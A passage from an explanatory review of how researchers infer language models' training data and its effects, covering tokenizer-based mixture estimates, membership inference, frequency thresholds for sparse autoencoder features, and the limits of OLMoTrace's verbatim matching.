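The method is very accurate under good conditions. For tokenizers trained on known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language. The error rose to 1.7 points when Hayase and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as their reference for a tokenizer trained on web text. For commercial tokenizers, the method estimates that the training data was 39% non-English text for GPT-4o and 63% code for GPT-3.5.

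These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the model's. For the first LLaMA, the method estimates that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training text, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model's. OLMo's tokenizer was built on the Pile, but the model was trained on a different corpus. Land and Bartolo confirmed 178 under-trained tokens among the 993 they tested in OLMo, compared with 14 in a Pythia model, which was trained on the Pile.

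The same problem affects estimates for single phrases. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used open corpora to work out how a token's position in the vocabulary relates to its frequency. From this, they estimate that web pages related to one Japanese adult film actress make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. No one outside OpenAI can check this estimate. GPT-4o could repeat only 54% of the tokens for spam, gambling and adult content, compared with 96% of ordinary Chinese tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think these phrases were common in pretraining but missing from later stages. OpenAI may instead have removed most of them after building the tokenizer, in which case 0.5% is much too high for the data the model was trained on.

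### Generated text and membership inference

Some methods don't need the weights or the tokenizer. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) have a model write text from neutral prompts, sort the text into domains with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's usual mistakes. The estimated domain shares overlapped with the true ones by 94% for OLMo-1B and 86% for Olmo 3. Assuming Olmo 3 had the same mixture as OLMo-1B would have given an overlap of 88%. The estimate for Olmo 3 put Wikipedia at 8.3% and books at 3.4%, but their true shares were 0.04% and 12.6%. Luo and colleagues also warn that later training, such as instruction tuning, can shift what a model writes away from its pretraining mixture.

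Researchers can approximate fine-tuning data, a smaller set used to adapt a finished model, by comparing the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference to select similar documents from the public web. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of each domain in the data, with an average error as low as 4.6 percentage points for the small model BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for pretraining because they don't have the random weights the model started with.

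Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that such tests barely beat random guessing on models trained on the Pile. The corpus is huge, the models go through it only once or a few times, and many texts outside it closely resemble texts in it.

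Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried a test that needed much more compute. They trained over 4,000 models on random halves of their datasets to compare models that had trained on a given text with models that hadn't. The test still scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repetition made texts easier to detect. For a 44-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once.

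Combining weak signals from many passages works better. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, report success with whole documents and collections of documents. This could help a publisher find out whether a developer trained on its books, but not how often a name or a fact appeared in the training data.

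## Does a concept's frequency decide whether a sparse autoencoder finds it?

A concept's frequency largely decides whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds it. An SAE is much more likely to have a feature for a common concept than for a rare one, and how common the concept must be depends on the SAE's size. It is less clear whether frequency matters in the SAE's training text, the model's, or both, because researchers often train the two on similar text and nobody seems to have fully separated the effects.

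### How an SAE works

An LRE tests for one relation that a researcher chose in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns its own dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers run text through a finished model, collect the hidden states at one layer and train the SAE on them, without changing the model.

For a hidden state $x$, an SAE with $N$ features computes

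$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th SAE feature and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which measures how much of that direction the hidden state contains. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features contribute nothing to a given hidden state. For the word "Paris" in a text about the Louvre, the SAE might add three times a direction for France to two times a direction for museums, with all other activations at zero.

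Training lowers the average of this loss over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every hidden state from a mixture of thousands of directions that nobody could interpret. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

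Common concepts have an advantage because the loss is an average over tokens. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works through the simplest case. Suppose a concept is present in a share $p$ of all tokens. Each time it appears, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no feature, but only the penalty $\lambda$ if it has one, because the SAE then reconstructs it perfectly. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reduction is 0.0009 for a concept found in one token per thousand, and a thousandth of that for a concept found in one per million. An SAE with $N$ features has the lowest loss when they represent the $N$ most common concepts.

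Real hidden states are less tidy, but they show the same tendency. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that reconstruction error is lower for more frequent n-grams. The tendency can also appear with images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE for an image model learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts in birds, which very few of the photographs show.

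### The test on Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for which Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. The SAEs had from 1 million to 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

To find out whether a concept had its own feature, the researchers gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then described what each feature responds to, based on texts that activate it, and a person judged whether a description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" was too broad, but a description that added "especially Richard Feynman" barely passed.

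They compared the results with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted each name in a stand-in for the SAEs' training text. The search required a space on both sides of the name, so it must have missed every name followed by a comma or full stop. It also counted the verb "lead" as the metal.

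In all four categories, the chance of finding a feature for a concept rose with the logarithm of the concept's frequency, following an S-shaped curve. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive features, which are features that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Frequency at which a feature has even odds |
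|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues divided out the number of alive features, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. That makes the rule more convincing than a fit to a single SAE would be.

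The figure of 12 million is a little uncertain. A feature that fires once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in a random sample of 10 million, so some of the largest SAE's "dead" features may be working features for very rare concepts.

### The dictionary sets the threshold

This threshold is a rate, whereas the LRE thresholds of about 1,000 to 4,500 co-occurrences are total counts. A rate of one in 12 million comes to 25,000 occurrences in Pythia's 300 billion training tokens and about 490,000 in Dolma 3's 5.9 trillion. A relation can therefore pass the LRE threshold just because training continues, while a concept's position on the SAE curve doesn't change as long as the mix of text stays the same.

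The SAE frequency threshold also differs between dictionaries trained on hidden states from the same layer of the same model. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens probably has no feature in the dictionary with 2.7 million alive features but probably has one in the dictionary with 12 million.

If the rule holds for other models, small SAEs miss some very familiar concepts. Merullo and colleagues counted "Australia" about 3.6 million times in the Pile, or roughly once in 100,000 tokens. An SAE would need about 100,000 alive features for an even chance of having one for Australia, and many published SAEs have only 16,000 features in total. For "Caroline Bright", which occurs 48 times, an SAE would need roughly six to seven billion.

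Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold may be connected to Zipf's law. Under this law, the $n$-th most common item in a collection, such as the words of a language, often has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/n$. If $N$ features go to the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept with a feature has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

Larger dictionaries also need more training text. If a concept has to appear a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn a feature for it, a dictionary ten times as large needs about ten times as much text, because the concepts it adds are about ten times rarer.

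### Features spent on the same concept

A larger dictionary uses some of its additional features to divide up concepts that a smaller one already covers, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

Michaud and colleagues show how concepts that are hard to represent with one direction could slow an SAE's discovery of rare concepts. The months, for example, form a circle (a type of manifold), which an SAE can cover with many features that each respond to a short arc. In a test on an artificial circle, dozens of features each lowered the loss a little further, so an SAE could use its features on such a shape instead of on rare concepts.

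In the theory, $n_i$ features on the $i$-th most common concept reduce its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$, and the concept's frequency is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A large $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall steeply from common to rare concepts, and a small $\beta$ means that extra features on the same concept keep helping for a long time. The SAE then has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

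At the minimum, one more feature must save equally much wherever it goes, so $\beta p_i n_i^{-\beta-1}$ has the same value for every concept. This gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

The SAE has discovered the concepts for which $n_i$ is at least about 1. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, their number $D(N)$ grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows more slowly:

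$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. Since $16^{0.75} = 8$, a dictionary 16 times as large finds only 8 times as many concepts. The number of features per concept falls as $i^{-4/3}$. This series sums to about 3.6, so the most common concept alone takes 1/3.6, or 28%, of the dictionary. An SAE with a million features would discover about 12,000 concepts, and one with 16 million would discover about 97,000.

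One such concept can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where one concept was a manifold and each of the others needed only one feature, an SAE with 100 million features discovered 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, but there are reasons to doubt it. The strongest is their own experiment on artificial manifolds. When the concept's strength varied from example to example, as it probably does in real models, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension. Firing frequencies also give reason for doubt. In SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Michaud and colleagues read this as an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. Even Zipf's law, with an exponent of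 1, gives only $\alpha = 0$. Discovery slows down only if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, which is positive, so at these values it would keep pace with the size of the dictionary. However, features can't be equated with concepts, and the exponents cover only the 100th to the 10,000th most active feature.

### A proof that common concepts come first

An SAE that is too small to represent every concept might miss the most common ones or blend several concepts into each direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this doesn't happen to the most common concepts.

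They assume that every hidden state is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set, and that the SAE may also use $K$ directions. Each concept must also sometimes occur without each of the others. To see why this matters, imagine a dictionary with a single word for a tree beside a pavement. This saves a word as long as the two appear together, but describing a tree in a field then takes a second word to cancel the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would make that second word unnecessary.

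The theorem says that an SAE of size $m$, trained to within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, recovers the $i$-th concept if

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the concepts are in order of frequency, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ doesn't depend on $m$. As the SAE grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and more concepts from the top of the list meet the condition.

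The guarantee covers few concepts. In the example above, where frequency falls as $1/i^2$, the number of concepts it covers is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so making the SAE 16 times wider guarantees only 4 times as many concepts. Under Zipf's law, it covers almost none. SAEs recovered many more concepts in simulations than the proof guarantees, so a stronger guarantee may be possible.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in all five larger SAEs, and features that fired more often were more likely to persist. If larger SAEs only split old features into narrower ones, far fewer should have persisted.

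Some broad features did disappear in SAEs of intermediate size. The feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest SAEs. This effect went away when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest. Some feature splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features.

These results support the prediction that common features are stable, but Peng and colleagues didn't count how often the concepts appeared in the embedding models' training data.

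### The model's text or the SAE's text?

A concept such as Richard Feynman has at least three frequencies in these experiments: how often he appeared in the model's training data, how often he appeared in the text used to train the SAE, and how often a feature fires. Researchers can measure the third without knowing what the feature represents.

A concept's frequency in the model's training data and its frequency in the SAE's training text could matter for different reasons. If Feynman rarely appeared in the model's training data, its hidden states may not represent him clearly enough for any SAE to find. A feature for him also barely lowers the SAE's loss if he is rare in the SAE's text, however well the model represents him. In the Claude experiment, the SAEs' text was very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so the two frequencies varied together. Templeton and colleagues say they can't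 tell how much each contributed.

The text used to train an SAE matters even when the model stays the same. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, in which a known direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained one SAE on text from the Pile and another on chat conversations, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests were too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a dedicated feature for them.

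They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before its chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the direction better than the one trained on the chat model with Pile text, so for this direction the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. However, they trained only one SAE per combination, on one small model.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used this dependence to find rare concepts. They started with an SAE for the language model Gemma 2B that had 16,384 features and had been trained on a corpus of web pages. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from the same corpus, then trained the SAE further on that text. They trained a control SAE further on the whole corpus. The specialised SAE had features for a significantly larger share of the tokens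 that are rare in physics papers. Both SAEs were trained on the same language model, so the difference can't come from the language model's training data.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. In place of the ordinary average over a batch of $n$ examples, they used

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t} \log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_j}\Bigr)$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. With $t = 5$, the formula gives 2.86, which is close to the higher loss. Rare concepts tend to have high losses, so the formula gives them more influence on training. SAEs trained this way detected more concepts, but their individual features controlled concepts somewhat less precisely. The bias towards common concepts therefore depends partly on minimising the ordinary average.

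Features for whole languages are harder to reconcile with the idea that frequency alone decides what an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, for features specific to one of 15 languages. They found fewer for the main languages of the SAEs' training text than for the others. To qualify, a feature had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of that language's example texts. Its firing rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. Of about two million features, 540 qualified.

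The method may explain this, because it doesn't count features that fire on fewer than 10% of tokens. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English features are more fine-grained because English dominates the training text of both the model and the SAEs. One English feature they found responds to conversation and another to formal writing. If a common language gets many narrow features, most of them will be left out of the count. Higher frequency can therefore give a concept more features but leave fewer that cover all of it.

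Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on untrained Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well automatic descriptions fitted their features. A random network still gives different tokens different hidden states, so an SAE can learn a feature for a common word even if the model has learned nothing about that word.

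The Claude experiment used one-word concepts, so part of its frequency curve might appear even with an untrained model. That probably doesn't explain the whole curve, because many of Sonnet's features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, which a detector for a single English word wouldn't do. But Templeton and colleagues don't report the curve for an untrained model.

### Rare features are less reproducible

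SAEs trained on the same model and text can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers used to start training. SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features between runs. One run could therefore find a rare concept that another misses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found much better agreement with TopK SAEs, and it depended on how often features fired. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, and paired each feature with its best counterpart in another run. A similarity of 1 means the same direction:

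| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Features vary a lot around these averages, especially rare features, some of which match well. A feature's firing frequency is also different from its concept's frequency. A feature may fire rarely because its concept is rare, or because it represents a narrow part of a common concept.

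Song and colleagues tested an SAE on artificial data, where the true concepts are known. They generated the data from 800 directions in ten equal groups, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, and gave the SAE only 80 features. The number of features a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.4. The most common group supplies 34% of the data and, by this formula, gets 47% of the features, or about 38. The rarest group supplies 3.4% and gets between one and two features for its 80 directions. An SAE can therefore exaggerate differences in frequency in the data.

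The total amount of text used to train the SAE matters, as well as how often a concept appears in it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model fixed and trained SAEs on random samples of different sizes from its hidden states, so each concept's relative frequency stayed about the same. For Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with much less text.

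In a dictionary of 16,000 features, one of the sizes they used, the rule from the Claude experiment puts the threshold at about one in 16,000 tokens. A concept at that frequency appears about 300 times in 5 million tokens and 3,000 times in 50 million. If the rule applies here, a few hundred appearances may not be enough for an SAE to learn a reproducible feature. But agreement may never get close to 100%, since even runs on identical data differ.

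### An experiment for an open corpus

With a fully open model, researchers could vary a concept's frequency in the model's text and in the SAE's text independently.

One half of the experiment would keep the model, Pythia, fixed and vary the text used to train SAEs on it. Researchers could choose several hundred names of towns or plants that are about equally common in the Pile. They would then add and remove passages in the SAE training text so that a random selection of the names each appear once in 10,000 tokens and the rest once in a million. For an SAE with 131,000 features, the threshold frequency for a name to get its own feature should lie between these values. If frequency in the SAE's training text matters, the names that appear more often there should get their own features much more often.

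In the other half, the researchers would use names with very different frequencies in the Pile, but balance the SAE's text so that each name is equally common in it. If only the SAE's text matters, names that are rare in the Pile should get features as often as common ones. Any gap would suggest that exposure during the model's training matters too.

Names that differ in frequency also tend to differ in other ways, such as length. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies Pythia without SAEs, reduces this problem by sorting tokens by their frequency in the Pile, using only lowercase ones, and matching the lengths of common and rare tokens. Retraining the model would be more reliable. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) did this for BERT by removing all sentences with certain verbs from the training data, then putting some back so that each verb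 appeared at a chosen frequency. In one experiment, each verb's total count varied while its singular and plural forms stayed equally common.

Nobody appears to have done the full experiment with SAEs. Kissane and colleagues come closest, because they varied both the text and the model. But they compared a base model with its chat version, and these differ in their later training rather than in how often a concept appeared in pretraining. The full experiment would also need a randomly initialised model as a control and several runs for each condition, because rare features are the least reproducible.

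### When features emerge in training

With checkpoints, researchers can keep the SAE's text fixed while the model's exposure grows, using less compute. Features from a separate SAE for each checkpoint would be hard to compare, because every SAE has its own dictionary. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead uses a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for every checkpoint. If a feature's direction has almost no length at an early checkpoint and is long at a later one, the feature emerged between them.

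The study compares Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Features found early in training tend to detect particular tokens, while later ones respond to more abstract groups of words. This fits the result for random networks, where an SAE can also find token detectors, and suggests that abstract features are better evidence of what a model has learned.

The study doesn't compare when features emerge with how often their concepts appeared in training, but Pythia's public data order would make this possible. A name that appears once in 100,000 tokens has occurred about 10,000 times by the first of these checkpoints, 40,000 times by the second and 2.9 million times by the third. If features for rarer names consistently emerged later, a likely reason would be that the model had seen those names less often, since the crosscoder uses the same text for every checkpoint.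 Rare names may also be harder to learn for other reasons, so matching them with common names would still matter.

### A missing feature doesn't mean a missing concept

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model must store its knowledge of the others in some form that has no dedicated feature in the SAE.

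A combination of broader features can sometimes represent a specific concept. For example, one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly notes that an SAE may contain information about a concept even if it fails the strict test of having one feature that is active on every example.

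An SAE can also lose information when it reconstructs a model's hidden states. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A linear probe trained on the original hidden states could test for a concept in that remainder, if there are enough labelled examples.

A search can also appear to find a concept that the SAE hasn't learned, especially when the dictionary is large. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* matched human-labelled concepts with the features of an untrained SAE. The matching scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that fits a concept by chance.

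## What does a word-for-word match between an output and the training data show?

A word-for-word match shows that a model's training data contained a string of words that the model later wrote. It doesn't show that the model learned the words from the matching document, or that they are true. Large numbers of matches can show more than a single match, such as whether a model repeats existing text more often than people do.

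Ai2's OLMoTrace takes a single answer from a model, highlights the parts that occur in the model's training data, and lists documents containing them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool works.

### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace starts once the model has finished writing, so it has no effect on the answer. It has five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. These stretches, called spans, can't begin or end in the middle of a word or continue past a full stop or line break.
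2. It keeps the least probable spans. To estimate a span's probability, it multiplies the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data, so long spans and spans with rare words come out lowest. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each span, picking them at random if there are more.
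4. It merges overlapping spans, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards words shared with the user's prompt and the model's answer, especially rare ones.

The first step is the hardest, because a 458-token answer contains 105,111 different stretches. OLMoTrace uses infini-gram's sorted list of suffixes, so it needs only one lookup per starting position, or 458 in total.

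Suppose the training data are again the six-token text "the cat saw the cat sleep", and the model writes "the cat saw a dog". The engine looks up the whole answer. The text doesn't contain it, but the search finds where it would go in the sorted list, between "sleep" and "the cat saw the cat sleep". Entries with the same beginning are next to each other in the list, so the engine can find the longest match by checking only these two neighbours. The first shares nothing with the beginning of the answer and the second shares "the cat saw", so "the cat saw" is the longest match from the start of the answer.

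The engine does the same for "cat saw a dog", "saw a dog" and so on. It drops the resulting matches, "cat saw" and "saw", because they are part of the first match.

OLMoTrace searches all the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Liu and colleagues tested it on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Its first three steps, which take up most of the computation, averaged 4.46 seconds.

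They also had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The first document in each list scored 1.82 on average, and the top five scored 1.50. A human expert's ratings for an earlier version of the tool averaged 1.90 and 1.43. The team tuned the tool using GPT-4o's ratings of these same conversations, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. The ratings measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a document can get the top score without having affected the answer.

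At its launch in April 2025, OLMoTrace supported two OLMo 2 models and a smaller model called OLMoE. Ai2 added it to Olmo 3 that November, and Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, reports that it also works with Olmo 3.1. It is unclear whether OLMoTrace covers Ai2's 2026 models, such as Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro. The core code is public, so anyone with a model's full training data could set up the same service for that model.

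### The Space Needle, a Hobbit story and a calculation

Liu and colleagues give three examples of how people might use OLMoTrace, the first of which is fact checking. An OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace found the same wording in the training data. Users can open the matching documents and, for most web pages, find the original address.

This match shows that the model didn't make up the claim, or at least that someone had made it before. The claim is true, but false claims can match too. For example, the words "Sydney is the capital of Australia" occur in the sentence "Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia". Ten matching pages may also be copies of one another rather than independent confirmations. To check the fact, a user has to read the pages and judge whether they are reliable, as with any web search. The match also doesn't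 show where the model learned the fact, since many other pages probably state it in different words.

In the second example, the model wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and OLMoTrace matched the phrase to a piece of fan fiction about Hobbits. The match shows that the phrase isn't original, but it is weak evidence that the model took it from the fan fiction. The phrase is short and ordinary, and Bilbo Baggins shouts it in the first *Hobbit* film, so it probably appears in many places. The tool also ranks documents higher when they share words with the rest of the answer. If ten documents contain the phrase and one is about Hobbits, that one will probably come first, even if the model learned the phrase from the other nine.

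In the third example, the model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One step of its solution was the calculation

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

which is the number of ways to choose four things from ten. The same line occurs in the data used to train the model after pretraining, so the model may have remembered the result instead of working it out. However, anyone who writes out this calculation in standard notation will produce nearly the same line. The match also covers only one step, and the model still had to recognise that the problem called for it. A better test of whether the model can do such calculations would be to ask for several that don't occur in its training data.

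### Are the matching documents the cause?

Liu and colleagues state that users should not interpret the matching documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

Others have dropped this caution. Ai2's own announcement of Olmo 3 says that OLMoTrace lets users see "not only what the model is doing, but why". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the matches as "influential samples" and links them to the output's "memorised origins". In its example, part of a Chinese sentence about a woman who likes books on technology, psychology and history also occurs in the later training data. The match alone can't show that this text influenced the output.

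Influence functions address that question more directly by estimating a document's effect from gradients, but they require too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace matches wording instead, which takes less computation. This method can be wrong because a document with the same words may have had no particular effect, and a document that did have an effect may use different words.

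### Stock phrases

*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of the first error. Willison asked Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to write a conference biography of him. The model wrongly described him as a co-founder of "co:here" who now worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace highlighted phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which it had found on a page about a man called Matt Hall. None of the documents it highlighted were about Willison.

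The phrase probably ranked highly because it is eight tokens long, and the product of eight token frequencies is tiny even if each token is common. The filter doesn't account for how often these words appear together. A biography of almost anyone in technology could contain them.

The second error occurs in the same example. The model correctly associated Willison with Datasette, his tool for exploring data, so its training data presumably included documents about him. OLMoTrace didn't show them, probably because they used different wording or because their matches were too short to pass the filter.

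### Renamed variables

Even small changes can hide the source of an output. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking fragments of known code and renaming some of the variables and functions, as a model might do to fit code into a user's program. Each word of at least four letters that occurred three or more times in a fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced by random characters.

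They then searched for the original among 100,000 pieces of code, using OLMoTrace and a system of their own. Their system finds 100 candidates with similar vectors, then compares many short pieces of text within them. In the table, a system scores 100% if the original always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
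| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Renaming a variable breaks an exact match everywhere the variable occurs. If the variable appears five times in a 60-token fragment, renaming it can split the fragment into six short pieces, each of which may also occur in many other files. OLMoTrace does better on seven-token fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word.

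Renaming may not explain the whole gap. OLMoTrace's scores cover only altered code, so there is no baseline for unaltered code. If the test kept the rule that spans end at line breaks, even unaltered code would match only one line at a time. The other system's scores also seem to come from a test that altered only half of the fragments, although more renaming made little difference to those scores.

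Gurioli and colleagues call this test preliminary. It shows that OLMoTrace often fails to find a source after simple edits, so an answer without long matches may still be a lightly edited copy. The fragments came from the corpus rather than from a model, so the test doesn't show how often models make such edits.

### Do models repeat existing text more than people do?

People also write phrases that others have written before, so matches alone don't show that a model copies. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared model-written and human-written texts by the share of their n-grams that never occur in the Pile. They had the largest Pythia model write 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt. The human texts were Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

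They had first tried text held out from the Pile, but a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. Overlaps that long rarely happen by chance. Merrill and colleagues calculate that almost every sequence of 23 or more tokens in independent writing should be new, assuming that most tokens are at least somewhat unpredictable. The matches for the Space Needle and the Hobbit story are shorter than that. The match for the binomial calculation may be longer, but its notation is very predictable, so the assumption doesn't hold.

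| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's texts | New in human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

About 7% of the ten-token sequences Pythia wrote appeared in its training data, the Pile, compared with 2% of those in human texts. Many of Pythia's repeats were software licences and standard code, including a 64-token piece of the Apache License that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The human texts were Reddit posts and papers, which contain much less code, so some of the difference may come from what Pythia wrote about rather than from a greater tendency to copy.

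How tokens are sampled from a model matters more than these averages suggest. At a lower temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, only 71% of Pythia's ten-token sequences were new. Pythia was also better at predicting the last token of sequences that occurred more often in the Pile.

Merrill and colleagues found that larger Pythia models repeated longer stretches of their training data. The longest match ending at each token averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human text.

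### Related phrases instead of exact matches

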